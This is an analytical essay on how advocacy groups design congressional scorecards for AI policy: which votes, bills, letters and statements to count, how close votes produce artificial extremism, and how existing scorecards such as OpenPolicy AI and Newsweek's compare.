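| Ron Wyden | 91% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 50% | 87% |
| Jon Ossoff | 90% | 91% | 92% | 80% | 50% | 81% |
| Amy Klobuchar | 51% | 76% | 100% | 97% | 50% | 75% |
| Marsha Blackburn | 42% | 84% | 77% | 100% | 50% | 71% |

Ossoff scores 48 points higher than Blackburn on growth and well-being and 20 points lower on safety. Little evidence supports either safety score, since Blackburn's rests on one bill and Ossoff's on one statement. The accountability scores of 50 look like a default, because the site lists no evidence under that principle for three of these four senators.

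Broad criteria also let in evidence that some readers would not expect. OpenPolicy AI's *Marsha Blackburn* gives full marks for a press release about the Kids Online Safety Act, which concerns social media. OpenPolicy AI's *Ron Wyden* counts a bill to limit facial recognition by immigration authorities. Both fit the OECD principles, but voters learn little from either about frontier AI. Some marks are also odd relative to each other. OpenPolicy AI's *Jon Ossoff* gives 0.50 to the senator's warning that AI-enabled scams threaten families, which it treats as a neutral claim, but 0.80 to praise for AI's potential to cure diseases and raise productivity.

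Ossoff's page also shows why dates need checking. It dates the moratorium vote to July 2001 instead of July 2025, and it lists a press release about a June 2023 hearing under February 2026. The site's formula gives older evidence less weight. If it uses the displayed dates, it will heavily discount the Senate's main AI vote and treat a three-year-old speech as recent.

The overall results are hard to interpret. In OpenPolicy AI's *All Politicians*, 34 senators score exactly 80%, including Bernie Sanders, a socialist, and Lindsey Graham, a conservative. Nine score 30%, including Cruz and Tina Smith, a Minnesota Democrat. At least eight of those nine must have voted against the moratorium, because only one senator did not, so that vote can't explain their low scores. More likely, the site has very little evidence on them, as it reports 26% confidence in eight of the nine scores.

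At the other extreme, Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, grades members of Congress only on whether their statements take catastrophic risk from AI seriously. Chris Van Hollen gets an A and Chuck Schumer a B, while on OpenPolicy AI they score 79% and 78%. Amram's grades are easier to interpret because they cover one subject, but they don't help a voter who cares about chatbots and children. A group covering several subjects would do better to print a score for each and leave out the total. If it covers only one, it should name that subject in the scorecard's title.

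### Marking politicians who want fewer rules

Many politicians oppose new AI laws for defensible reasons. Some want one national standard. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* collects endorsements of the moratorium, which originally ran for ten years. The US Chamber of Commerce argued that a patchwork of state and local rules would hurt small businesses most. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, saw the moratorium as a compromise "that prioritizes getting regulation right over getting it fast". A supporter of a single standard may want a strict or a weak one. The Senate negotiators' draft of September 2026 would have overridden state laws but given the federal government the power to block a model.

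Others want light rules at every level. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, Cruz calls for a "light-touch" approach and introduces the SANDBOX Act. The bill would let companies get outdated federal rules waived or modified while they test AI products, but they would still have to reduce risks and report unexpected incidents. The framework also aims to stop "nefarious uses of AI against Americans", one of the five pillars listed in R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*.

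Some people would rely on enforcing existing laws. Cruz argues in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Will AI’s Future be American?* that criminal, liability, contract and consumer law already cover AI, so state rules duplicate them. On the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) take a similar view in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*. They ask why anyone should panic "when you could just use existing laws", and object to proposals that would let the largest AI firms coordinate with each other. American technology policy has traditionally punished companies after a product does harm, according to an article on the website of the advocacy group Encode. Free-market think tanks and some academics oppose requiring government approval before models are released.

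The main reply is that a lawsuit comes too late to prevent a catastrophe. Existing law can also be vague about what a company should have done. In *What the Framework Does–and Does Not Do*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the White House's AI framework keeps existing child protection laws in force but sets no enforceable technical standard, and the firm expects more litigation as a result.

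A group that favours binding rules can fairly give all these politicians low marks if it names the criterion accurately, for example "supports new binding federal rules" rather than "protects Americans from AI". It should also distinguish politicians who oppose such rules from those who have said nothing. Cruz, unlike most candidates, has published a detailed position that voters can accept or reject.

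A group can score politicians who think existing law is enough by whether they try to get it enforced. It could give marks for asking a regulator to act against an AI company, or for voting to fund the agencies that enforce consumer law. OpenPolicy AI's *Amy Klobuchar* records an example from January 2026, when the senator said the chatbot Grok had violated the Take It Down Act by altering photos of people without their consent. A politician who calls existing law sufficient but has never asked anyone to enforce it would get no marks. These marks belong in their own column, because in a combined score a few letters to regulators could cancel out a politician's opposition to every new law.

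Each criterion should describe a policy and treat a candidate's position on any particular bill as evidence of their view on that policy. In *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster*, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, attacks Blackburn's AI bill but supports giving CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, more money and authority to evaluate frontier models together with their developers. A criterion worded "supports Blackburn's bill" would give a politician who shared this position the same score as one who wants no testing at all.

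### Three demands turned into criteria

On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) wrote to the Senate's leaders with 19 other organisations and five individuals. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies. They asked that any federal AI law let the government set binding safety standards, require independent audits, and leave states free to go further than Congress. They called these demands a minimum, and described whistleblower protection and further rules on children's chatbots as important but separate issues. A lobbyist can use the demands as written, but a scorecard maker must first define "binding", "independent" and "strong".

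Some rules can apply to all three criteria. The marker considers acts from 3 January 2025, when the current Congress began, until a closing date a few weeks before publication. An act may be a vote, sponsoring or cosponsoring a bill, or a written or recorded statement by the politician. For each mark, the marker saves a link to the source, a dated copy of it, and the sentence or clause that decided the mark. Politicians with no relevant act get "no record" instead of a zero.

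| Demand | 2 marks | 1 mark | 0 marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding government standards | Backs a law under which a federal body sets safety requirements for frontier developers and can fine them or block a release | Backs a law that binds developers but lets them choose the safety measures | Backs only voluntary measures, or opposes binding federal standards |
| Independent audits | Backs compulsory evaluation by a government body, or by an auditor the developer does not choose, with published findings | Backs compulsory evaluation, but the developer picks the auditor or the findings stay secret | Backs only voluntary testing, or opposes compulsory evaluation |
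| No loss of strong state laws | Backs letting states enforce stricter AI safety laws than the federal one | Backs overriding state laws only with federal rules at least as strict | Backs overriding or freezing state laws without such rules |

The signatories' main point on standards is that government, not the companies, should write them, so the difference between 2 marks and 1 depends on who decides what a developer must do. A "duty of care" is a borderline case. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), senators were debating whether the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This would earn 1 mark, because the developer chooses the steps and the secretary only reviews them. It would earn 2 if the law also let the secretary define "reasonable" and punish developers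 who fell short. The Obernolte–Trahan draft, which would require developers to publish their own safety frameworks, would also earn 1 unless other clauses let an agency set what the frameworks must contain.

On audits, the signatories ask for evaluations that are "substantive, transparent, and independent". The table defines "transparent" as publishing the findings and "independent" by who chooses the auditor. It leaves out "substantive" because two markers would rarely agree on it. The Obernolte–Trahan draft requires audits of the leading AI companies twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That earns at least 1 mark, and could earn 2 depending on the clauses on auditors and publication. Stan reported that Klobuchar said any agreement must make developers work with government experts to verify and test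 models. This is compulsory and involves the government, but she did not mention publishing the findings, so it also gets 1. A politician who wanted only voluntary testing through CAISI would get 0. A group that finds this harsh could add a level for voluntary testing with public money, but should do so before marking begins.

The demand about state laws is ambiguous. The signatories want states to keep the right to add their own rules, which excludes any federal override. But they also write that Congress should not replace strong state laws with "weaker federal standards", which might allow replacing them with equally strong ones. The table gives 2 marks for the first position and 1 for the second, a distinction that a simple mark for or against preemption would miss. For example, OpenAI published a proposal in June 2026 that would write state laws from California, New York and Illinois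 into federal law, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* explains. A politician who endorsed it would get 2 marks if states could still go further and 1 if they could not.

The marker also has to decide whether federal rules are "at least as strict". Brown University (2025) has a useful method in its framework for assessing AI bills, which is to check whether a bill has the expected components and how far it addresses them. A marker could list every duty in the three state laws and check whether the federal bill contains each one. The Obernolte–Trahan draft gets 0 for its freeze on state laws unless it passes that comparison.

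A politician who supports this draft would therefore earn 1 mark for standards, 1 or 2 for audits and probably 0 for state laws. Opposition is harder to mark because politicians can have different reasons for it. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times, and Roll Call quoted a safety group that thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Other politicians might oppose it because it regulates too much. A marker should give marks for opposing a bill only if the politician gave a reason that fits one of the criteria.

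The Senate negotiations leave even less to mark. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether the senators would introduce a bill before the election. Klobuchar's statement on testing counts because it is public and specific. Thune took part in the same talks, but these criteria give no marks for taking part. Unless he has voted, signed a bill or made a statement on one of the three demands, his entry should be "no record".

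## Choosing which recorded votes to count

There is little dispute about what a legislator did in a roll call. But Congress holds hundreds of roll calls a year, and a group scoring legislators has to decide which to count. Two groups with the same views could pick different votes and give the same senator very different scores.

### Who picks the votes, and how many

LCV (2026) lists some of the reasons behind its expert panel's choice of votes: national importance, the margin of the vote, the range of issues, and the implications for racial and environmental justice. According to LCV's *National Environmental Scorecard* (2025), the votes should have given members "a real choice", so the panel rarely includes matters on which nearly everyone agreed. For 2025 it chose 34 Senate votes and 32 House votes, a record total.

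The panel includes environmental groups such as the Sierra Club and Earthjustice, but also Public Citizen and People for the American Way, which work mainly on other subjects. The list of votes is similarly broad and includes an amendment to protect collective bargaining by federal employees and the confirmation of Pam Bondi as attorney general. LCV gives reasons for both, and Bondi did end the Justice Department's environmental justice programmes on her first day. But a voter who cares only about pollution gets a score that partly reflects union rights. An AI group that asks unions, privacy groups and child safety campaigners to help pick its votes could also end up scoring votes on subjects other than AI.

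Most other recent scorecards are shorter. The American Civil Liberties Union's *How Your Elected Officials Are Voting on Key Legislation* (2026) scores 12 House bills and 7 Senate bills for 2025. Heritage Action (2026) had issued 12 key votes and 8 key cosponsorships by March, 15 months into the current Congress. The Republican Liberty Caucus' *Liberty Index 2026* (2026) uses 20 House votes and scores only Republicans, because it is meant to distinguish them from one another.

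When a scorecard counts only a few votes, each one has a large effect on the score. With seven votes, each is worth about 14 points of a senator's score. The ACLU reports that ten Republicans in Congress sided with it at least 25% of the time, and says they played an important part in fights over free speech and AI regulation. A senator who cast all seven votes would reach 25% by agreeing with the ACLU twice.

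In *Pick Your Poison*, a dissertation on how interest groups select roll calls, Kisaalita (2020) drew hundreds of random samples of votes from the congressional record. Samples of 25 votes were enough to place legislators on a liberal-to-conservative scale consistently with the full record. This result is useful to groups that rate general ideology, but it doesn't help much with AI, because Congress has not held 25 roll calls on AI and a group that picks its votes by hand is not sampling at random.

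### Announcing votes in advance

LCV keeps a running list of votes it may use, but makes its final choice only after the year's session ends. It does give members partial warning. In February 2026, for example, it wrote to the House opposing two bills on voter registration and said it would "strongly consider" scoring votes on them (LCV, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is stricter and counts only recorded votes on legislation for which it has formally communicated its position.

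The Chamber's rule makes it harder to favour particular people, as does publishing a rubric before the research starts. A group that chooses votes at the end of the year could leave out one that would lower its allies' scores. Even if it never does, a politician with a bad score can accuse it of doing so.

Strict advance notice can also be impractical for a small group. During a budget debate, senators can vote on dozens of amendments in one night, some of them only hours old, and the group may not manage to take a position before each vote. It could instead announce a rule at the start of the year, such as counting every recorded vote on a clause that would override state AI laws. Members would then know what counts, and the group would not have to predict which amendments will reach the floor.

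ProgressivePunch, a website that rates members of Congress from a progressive perspective, selects votes by formula. It keeps a list of "hard-core" progressives, 11 in the Senate and 39 in the House, and counts any vote on which most of them opposed most Republicans. This excludes unanimous votes, such as the site's example of a National Groundhog Day measure that passed 429 to 0.

ProgressivePunch's formula prevents hand-picking of votes, but the group still has to decide who is a progressive. Members can join the list by scoring above 92.5% on "crucial" votes, so the existing list influences who gets added. The formula also guarantees that every vote it counts sets the left of the Democratic Party against most Republicans. On AI, where each party disagrees internally, such a formula would miss some of the most informative votes. It might not count a vote that split both parties evenly.

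### Procedural votes

Many roll calls decide how Congress will handle a bill rather than whether to pass it. The Senate votes on cloture, which ends debate, and the House votes on a "rule" that sets the terms for debating a major bill. Either chamber can vote to send a bill back to committee. These votes may settle a bill's fate, but members often follow their party on procedure even when they disagree with it about the bill itself.

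LCV publishes no general rule on procedural votes. Its 2025 Senate list contains one, a motion by Raphael Warnock of Georgia to send the budget bill back to the Finance Committee, which the Senate rejected 48 to 51. The motion instructed the committee to protect manufacturing jobs in clean energy, so LCV could reasonably treat it as a vote on those jobs. The list has no cloture votes. By contrast, End Citizens United Action Fund (2026), an anti-corruption group, explicitly includes "procedural actions" among the things it grades.

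Kisaalita shows how much can depend on the choice with the example of Neil Gorsuch, whom the Senate confirmed to the Supreme Court in April 2017. It took four votes:

1. A first attempt to end debate failed with 55 votes, because it needed 60. Four Democrats supported it.
2. Republicans changed the rules so that a simple majority could end debate, by 52 to 48, with no defections on either side.
3. A second attempt to end debate succeeded, again with 55 votes. Three Democrats supported it: Heidi Heitkamp, Joe Manchin and Joe Donnelly.
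4. The Senate confirmed Gorsuch by 54 to 45, with the same three Democrats in favour.

The American Conservative Union scored only the rule change, the one vote of the four on which Heitkamp, Manchin and Donnelly had sided with their party. For the year, the group gave Heitkamp and Donnelly 0% and Manchin 8%, and placed all three in its "Coalition of the Radical Left". The scored vote did not show that they had helped to put a conservative judge on the Supreme Court.

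On the first vote, the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, voted against ending debate because Senate rules let only a member of the winning side ask for the vote to be held again. A scorer who copied the roll call without knowing this would have wrongly recorded McConnell as an opponent of Gorsuch.

Kisaalita also found that procedural votes and amendments reproduced the overall ranking of legislators best, while votes on final passage did much worse. Procedural votes are therefore useful for measuring where someone stands between left and right, but a group that rates a single issue needs to be more selective. It can fairly count a procedural vote if the vote decided the fate of one identifiable proposal and members understood this at the time. A motion to table an amendment on AI audits would qualify, because senators often kill amendments that way, but a vote on the House rule for a bill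 with fifty unrelated sections would not.

### Why close votes make everyone look extreme

In *How Interest Groups Select Issues for Rating Voting Records*, Fowler (1982) found that groups concentrate on prominent roll calls rather than picking a representative sample of votes. As Kisaalita summarises the argument, this tilts the ratings towards a few issues and makes Congress look more polarised. Fowler also warned that groups may not select votes consistently from year to year, so a member's scores may not be comparable over a long career.

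The economist James Snyder gave a more precise explanation in 1992. If legislators are placed on a line from the strongest opponents of a policy to its strongest supporters, each vote has a cutpoint, the place on the line that divides those who vote yes from those who vote no. Groups tend to choose close votes, which have cutpoints near the middle of the chamber. If all the cutpoints lie there, a moderate supporter gets the same score as a strong one, a result Snyder called "artificial extremism".

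A small example shows how large the effect can be. In it, 101 legislators hold positions on a scale, one at each whole number from 0 to 100, and a group that favours the high end scores them on ten votes. On each vote, legislators at or above the cutpoint vote the group's way. A legislator's score is the percentage of the ten votes on which they did so.

In the first case, the cutpoints are spread evenly, at 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95. The five legislators from 0 to 4 get every vote wrong and score 0, and the six from 95 to 100 get every vote right and score 100. The other 90 score in between.

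If the ten cutpoints instead sit in the middle, at 45.5, 46.5 and so on up to 54.5, everyone from 0 to 45 scores 0 and everyone from 55 to 100 scores 100. That puts 92 people at the two extremes and only 9 in between, although nobody has changed their views.

| Legislator's position | Score with spread cutpoints | Score with packed cutpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 49 | 50 | 40 |
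| 51 | 50 | 60 |
| 60 | 60 | 100 |
| 90 | 90 | 100 |

If the chosen votes all split legislators at about the same point, somewhere between 40 and 60 on the scale, voters can't tell a legislator at 40 from one at 10, and legislators at 40 and 60 appear to disagree about everything.

Cutpoints can also all move in the same direction. Suppose the next year's ten votes have cutpoints at 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50, because the group's opponents proposed more radical bills. A legislator at 32 scored 30 with the original spread and now scores 60. *Comparing Interest Group Scores across Time and Chambers* (Groseclose, Levitt and Snyder, 2014) describes such changes as the scale "shifting" and "stretching" and offers a statistical correction. For a group with a handful of AI votes, it is simpler to avoid presenting a year-to-year change in a legislator's score as a change of mind.

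Scorecards commonly select close votes. Vote Smart lists a very close margin among its criteria for key votes, and LCV also considers the margin. On 32 of LCV's 34 Senate votes for 2025, the smaller side had at least 38 votes. The scores split much as Snyder would have predicted, with 11 senators at 100, 21 at 0, and nobody between Susan Collins of Maine, a Republican with 31, and John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, a Democrat with about 80. In the House, more than 170 Republicans got 0 and 118 Democrats got 100, a figure also reported in *Greens look to midterms with congressional scorecard* (Cama, 2026).

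The two lopsided votes on the Senate list show differences between senators that the close votes don't. The Senate confirmed Doug Burgum as interior secretary by 80 to 17, and that vote is the only reason the Democrats Alex Padilla and Richard Blumenthal scored 97 instead of 100. In the other, the Senate voted 72 to 25 against overturning a federal strategy of removing barred owls from forests to save the rarer spotted owl. The owl vote was the only one of the year on which LCV approved of how the Republicans John Boozman and Tom Cotton voted.

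Scoring several votes on the same question also puts their cutpoints close together. On 22 May 2025 the Senate voted to block three Californian rules on vehicle pollution, by 51 to 44, 51 to 45 and 49 to 46. LCV counted all three votes. Each rule matters separately, but a senator who thinks California should not set its own vehicle standards loses three marks for one opinion. An AI group could do the same by counting five amendments to a single preemption clause.

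### When a sharp dividing line is useful or real

A group deciding whom to endorse needs to know who is just above its threshold and who is just below, and votes with cutpoints near the threshold are best for that. In the example, the packed votes give the legislators at 49 and 51 scores of 40 and 60, while the spread votes give both 50. A group trying to win the next close vote also cares most about members in the middle, and has little reason to find out whether a firm opponent is at 10 or at 30. But the same scores are misleading when the group presents them to voters as a measure of how strongly each member supports the cause.

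The other reply is that the parties now vote in blocs, so extreme scores may be accurate. Suppose half the legislators have positions between 0 and 20 and the other half between 80 and 100. Any vote with a cutpoint between 20 and 80 then divides them the same way. A group that picked such votes at random would still give everyone 0 or 100. The scores would hide differences within each party, but the gap between the parties would be real.

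Kisaalita's dissertation tested this on the House ratings of Americans for Democratic Action and the American Conservative Union from 1980 to 2017. It compared the votes each group chose each year with a benchmark of up to 20 votes, selected statistically to cover the range from liberal to conservative. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average distance between the parties was 2.07 with the benchmark votes and 1.83 with either group's votes. The groups' votes therefore made the parties look closer together, the opposite of artificial extremism, and also showed more variation within each party. Kisaalita concludes that the groups now choose votes that expose small differences among members, perhaps to pressure individuals.

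This is good evidence that artificial extremism is not inevitable, but it doesn't show that Snyder's worry is out of date. For each part of the scale, the benchmark uses the vote that separates the two sides most cleanly, and in a Congress with disciplined parties that method may itself favour party-line votes. The study also covers two groups that rate general ideology, and the wide gap in LCV's 2025 scores shows that an issue group can still produce ratings with almost none in the middle.

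A single-issue scorecard may also measure little besides party. Kisaalita examined education votes in four Congresses, including votes chosen by the National Education Association, a teachers' union. Legislators' rankings on education correlated at about 0.95 or more with their rankings on all votes, so knowing a member's general politics was enough to predict the education score. It is too early to say whether AI votes will follow the same pattern, but disputes such as the one between Cruz and Blackburn suggest that they do not yet.

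The choice of votes can spread out one party's scores while bunching the other's together, as it does in the Freedom Index, published by the conservative magazine The New American. *The Freedom Index* (2025) covers ten votes in each chamber. House Republicans averaged 69% and House Democrats 2%, while the Senate averages were 79% and 1%. Six of the House votes split the parties. The other four passed easily, by margins such as 409 to 15 for a bill on ticket prices, and the magazine sided with the small minority each time. Dozens of House Republicans voted with the magazine on the six party-line votes and against it on the other four, which gave them scores of exactly 60%. Only 14 House members scored 100%.

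The list's cutpoints form two clusters, one between the parties and another far inside the Republican Party. None are inside the Democratic Party, so nearly all Democrats score at or close to 0. This suits a magazine that wants to tell its readers which Republicans are reliable, but a Democratic primary voter would learn almost nothing from the list.

The next edition, The New American's *The Freedom Index* (2026), had House averages of 71% for Republicans and 5% for Democrats. Part of the Democrats' small rise came from a vote on a law regulating stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency. The magazine gave members credit for opposing the law because, in its view, the law expanded government control over private finance. Many Democrats got this credit, including Maxine Waters, who had opposed the bill for nearly the opposite reason, that it was too weak on consumer protection. Such a vote doesn't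 fit Snyder's model, which assumes that all the opponents are on one side of the cutpoint. AI bills that combine light federal rules with preemption of state laws are likely to attract the same mixture of opponents.

### The AI votes of 2025 and 2026

A group that wants to score AI votes has few to choose from, and most are flawed because either nearly everyone voted the same way or the AI provision was a small part of a large bill.

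| Vote | Result | What a yes reveals |
|---|---|---|
| House: Take It Down Act, April 2025 | 409–2 | Support for punishing people who publish intimate images without consent |
| House: budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, May 2025 | 215–214 | Support for the president's tax and spending plans |
| Senate: removing the moratorium, July 2025 | 99–1 | Almost nothing, since the moratorium's backers voted yes too |
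| Senate: defence bill with a rule on AI chip exports, October 2025 | 77–20 | Support for the defence bill |
| House: Remote Access Security Act, January 2026 | 369–22 | Support for extending export controls to chips that foreign users rent over the internet |
| House: KIDS Act, June 2026 | Passed | Support for a package on children's online safety, including chatbots |

The Senate vote on the moratorium concerned AI alone, but only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Cruz voted to remove it, probably because it was certain to lose once Blackburn had turned against it. A group that scored this vote would credit Cruz for opposing his own policy. LCV scored six other votes on the budget bill from the same day. An AI group with a rule like LCV's against counting consensus votes would leave the moratorium vote out.

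The House vote on the Take It Down Act has the same problem. Only two members voted no, the Republicans Thomas Massie and Eric Burlison, and Massie called the bill a slippery slope that was ripe for abuse. A scorecard that counted this vote would raise the scores of the 409 members who voted yes equally and lower the scores of two members whose objection had more to do with free speech than with AI.

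The House vote on the budget bill can't be read as a vote on AI, even though it was the only time either chamber passed the moratorium. The bill ran to more than a thousand pages on taxes, health care, immigration and energy. Every Democrat who voted opposed it, and would have done so without the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted yes, but twelve days later she wrote on X that she had not known about the moratorium, was "adamantly OPPOSED" to it, and "would have voted NO if I had known this was in there". The bill passed by one vote, so a no from Greene would have defeated it if everyone else had voted the same way.

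Marking Greene as a supporter of the moratorium would mislead voters, because by June she was one of its loudest opponents in the House. This is true even if a scorer thinks legislators should read bills before voting, and even though her statement does not prove how she would have voted under pressure from the president and party leaders.

LCV and the ACLU both scored the budget bill, and LCV counted it twice. Scoring it makes more sense for them than for an AI group, because cuts to clean energy credits and money for immigration enforcement were among the bill's main parts. An AI group could defend counting a bundled bill if it had told every member beforehand that it would score the vote as one on the moratorium. Members then couldn't say they hadn't known, though they could still say that other parts of the bill mattered more.

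The case for counting the defence bill vote is even weaker. The Senate's version contained the GAIN AI Act, which, according to Steptoe, would require companies that want to export advanced chips to countries of concern to certify that American buyers have priority. Few senators would have voted against the entire military budget over that provision, and negotiators dropped the provision from the final law.

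The KIDS Act combines several proposals on children and the internet. One, the SAFE BOTs Act, would require chatbots to tell minors that they are not human. A group focused on chatbots might use the vote on the KIDS Act after checking the House clerk's records to confirm that members voted by name and reading the rest of the bill for anything else that could explain a no vote. The Remote Access Security Act vote is the easiest in the table to interpret because the bill had one subject. Even so, a scorecard about the safety of frontier models could count it only by treating export controls as a safety measure. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, passed the Senate by unanimous consent in January 2026, so there are no individual votes to score.

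Committees also record votes, and their members can vote on one AI bill at a time. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 to approve the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress a say over chip exports to China. But a committee vote covers only the committee's few dozen members, and this one was also nearly unanimous.

Combining several of these votes into one score makes the problem worse. Suppose a group that favours regulation scores the House on the Take It Down Act, the Remote Access Security Act and the budget bill, and counts a no on the budget bill as the right answer. A typical Democrat would score 100, and a typical Republican, who got only the budget vote wrong, would score 67. The first two votes hardly separate anyone, so nearly all of the difference comes from the budget bill, which had the least to do with AI. The score would mostly record who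 supported the president's budget, even though it would look like a finding about the parties and AI. Until Congress votes on a disputed AI proposal by itself, a group would do better to list these votes with a short explanation of each and keep them out of the ranking.

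## Scoring statements, bills and letters when votes are few

With so few usable votes on AI, a scorecard has to rely on other things politicians do: sponsoring and cosponsoring bills, signing letters, working in committee, giving speeches, posting on social media and running campaign websites. This evidence is plentiful but varies in quality. An act reveals more about a politician's position if it required the politician to give something up, such as staff time or a donor's goodwill, and if politicians who do it usually vote in line with it later.

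### What each act costs

A bill takes more work than a statement or a letter. The sponsor's staff must draft it and find allies, and opponents then have an exact text to attack. Even so, the text may fall short of what the sponsor wants. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Congresswoman Trahan (2026) recalls that requirements like those in the FRONTIER Act, a bill she and Jay Obernolte had introduced a few months earlier, had seemed the most she could expect while Republicans controlled Congress. Sponsors may also be thinking of the next election. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Jon Husted of Ohio as part of a "last-ditch effort" by Republicans to change the politics of AI. The bill was meant to keep households from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need. A scorer should still count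 such a bill, because it puts a specific proposal on the record.

Cosponsoring a bill takes much less effort. House members join a bill through a form that its sponsor signs, and on some bills they can add or remove their names almost until the vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sponsorship and Cosponsorship of House Bills*. In the late 1970s the typical House member cosponsored 147 bills in one Congress, and one member cosponsored 563. Members also trade signatures, so some cosponsorships are favours to colleagues.

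One signature on an AI bill is therefore modest evidence of support, and a missing signature is hardly evidence of anything. The American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* lists a single cosponsor for Senator Mark Warner's Workforce Transparency Act of 2026, but it would be wrong to count the other 98 senators as opponents. Still, members can cosponsor a bill without waiting for their leaders to schedule a vote, and cosponsorship has remained more bipartisan than voting. On AI, it may reveal disagreements within a party that don't show up in roll-call votes.

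A signed letter is evidence only of support for what the letter requests. Signers of a general call to act on AI could favour a strict law or a weak one, but signing a letter that asks leaders to pass a named bill is close to cosponsoring it. AJP Action's *Palestine Congressional Scorecard* (2026), from a group that campaigns for Palestinian rights, counts public letters alongside bills, resolutions and votes. Engine, which represents technology startups, also treats letters as actions and gives actions more weight than statements. A scorer should read each letter before deciding whether it is closer to a statement or an action. For example, FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026) covers a letter from September 2026 that urged Congress to respond before "true catastrophes occur". That phrase alone would not justify marking a signer as a supporter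 of audits or binding standards.

Committee work can take a lot of effort, but only the committee's members can do it. An amendment offered at a markup is good evidence because it has a text. Remarks at a hearing are weaker evidence and can help a politician avoid a question. In December 2025, according to Axios' *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028* (2025), a spokesperson for Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez declined to say whether the congresswoman supported a moratorium on building data centres, and pointed instead to remarks at a hearing about the harm of failing to regulate.

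A speech or a post usually carries little political risk, and the politician can delete the post. The risk is greater when the message may annoy the politician's own side. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI. President Trump soon called the warnings a hoax, so Luna's post was riskier for her than similar posts were for Democrats. Campaign websites probably deserve a little more trust than posts, because campaigns choose the wording carefully and leave it up for months. But when the Center for AI Policy checked such sites in 2024, most did not mention AI.

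### Whether cosponsors vote for their bills

Most studies of whether politicians follow through have looked at cosponsorship. Bernhard and Sulkin's *Commitment and Consequences* (2013) examined all House cosponsorships from 1989 to 2005 to find members who later voted against a bill they had signed. Bernhard and Sulkin expected this to be rare, because a signature helps a sponsor only if colleagues can trust it, and expected members who broke their word to have more trouble winning support for their own bills. The results fitted both predictions.

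Cosponsors do sometimes vote against their own bills. In May 2014 the House passed the USA Freedom Act, a bill on government surveillance, by 303 votes to 121, with 76 of its 152 cosponsors voting no. Kirkland and Harden (2016) use this case to introduce their study of such reversals, *Representation, Competing Principals, and Waffling on Bills in US Legislatures*. Some cosponsors switch because their leaders oppose the bill. In 2010, six Republican senators voted against a commission on the national debt that they had cosponsored, after their leader, Mitch McConnell, came out against it. Others object to changes in the text. House leaders had weakened the surveillance bill's protections shortly before the vote, so many of the 76 probably still wanted the version they had cosponsored.

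Kirkland and Harden analysed 46 state legislative chambers and found that cosponsors were most likely to defect when their constituents and their party leaders wanted different things. The pattern was stronger in majority parties, whose leaders decide what comes to a vote. It was less general in the US House of 2011–12. Democrats from more ideologically extreme districts defected more often, but district ideology made no difference among Republicans. If the state results carry over to AI, a member's signature is least reliable when their voters want AI rules and their party leaders do not.

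These studies have an important limitation for AI. A cosponsor can break a commitment only if the bill reaches a final vote, and leaders mostly schedule bills they expect to pass. Nobody knows how the cosponsors of the many AI bills stuck in committee would have voted. A scorecard should therefore present a cosponsorship as support for the text on the date of signing. If the member later votes no, the scorer has to check whether the text changed before treating the vote as a reversal.

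### Newsweek's scale from sceptic to booster

At the end of September 2026, Newsweek published an AI Policy Scorecard that combined votes, sponsored bills and public statements. It covered 537 members of Congress, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest on the site Newsroom America. Congress has 535 voting seats, so the total presumably includes some non-voting House delegates. Newsweek rated members from 1 (AI Skeptic) to 5 (AI Booster) in five categories: safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, national security, and data centres.

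The parties differed most on data centres. Republicans averaged 3.64, which Newsweek calls "Lean Booster", and Democrats 1.97, or "Lean Skeptic". Their averages were close in the other four categories. On national security, for example, which includes competition with China, Republicans averaged 4.4 and Democrats 3.9.

The categories should stay separate because an overall average can hide strong views. Suppose a Democrat has the party's average scores on data centres (1.97) and national security (3.9), and a neutral 3 on the other three subjects. The overall average is 2.97, almost the same as that of a member with no strong views on any of the five. Yet this Democrat wants fewer data centres and a strong American lead over China, two aims that may conflict.

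Each label also covers different beliefs. One member may be a sceptic because they think AI could cause a catastrophe, and another because they think it is an overpriced product that will never work as promised. The first would want the government to test frontier models, while the second might think testing a waste of money. "Booster" is just as ambiguous on national security, since a member who wants to keep America ahead by banning sales of advanced chips to China also wants to restrict one of the country's largest technology industries.

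The case for a single scale is that Congress may be dividing along one line. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two possible coalitions: progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who would curb technology companies and slow AI development, and pragmatists in both parties who would speed up AI adoption. Sceptic and booster are reasonable names for these camps. But these alliances may not form, and the difference between the Democrats' scores on data centres and national security suggests that many members would not fit neatly into either camp.

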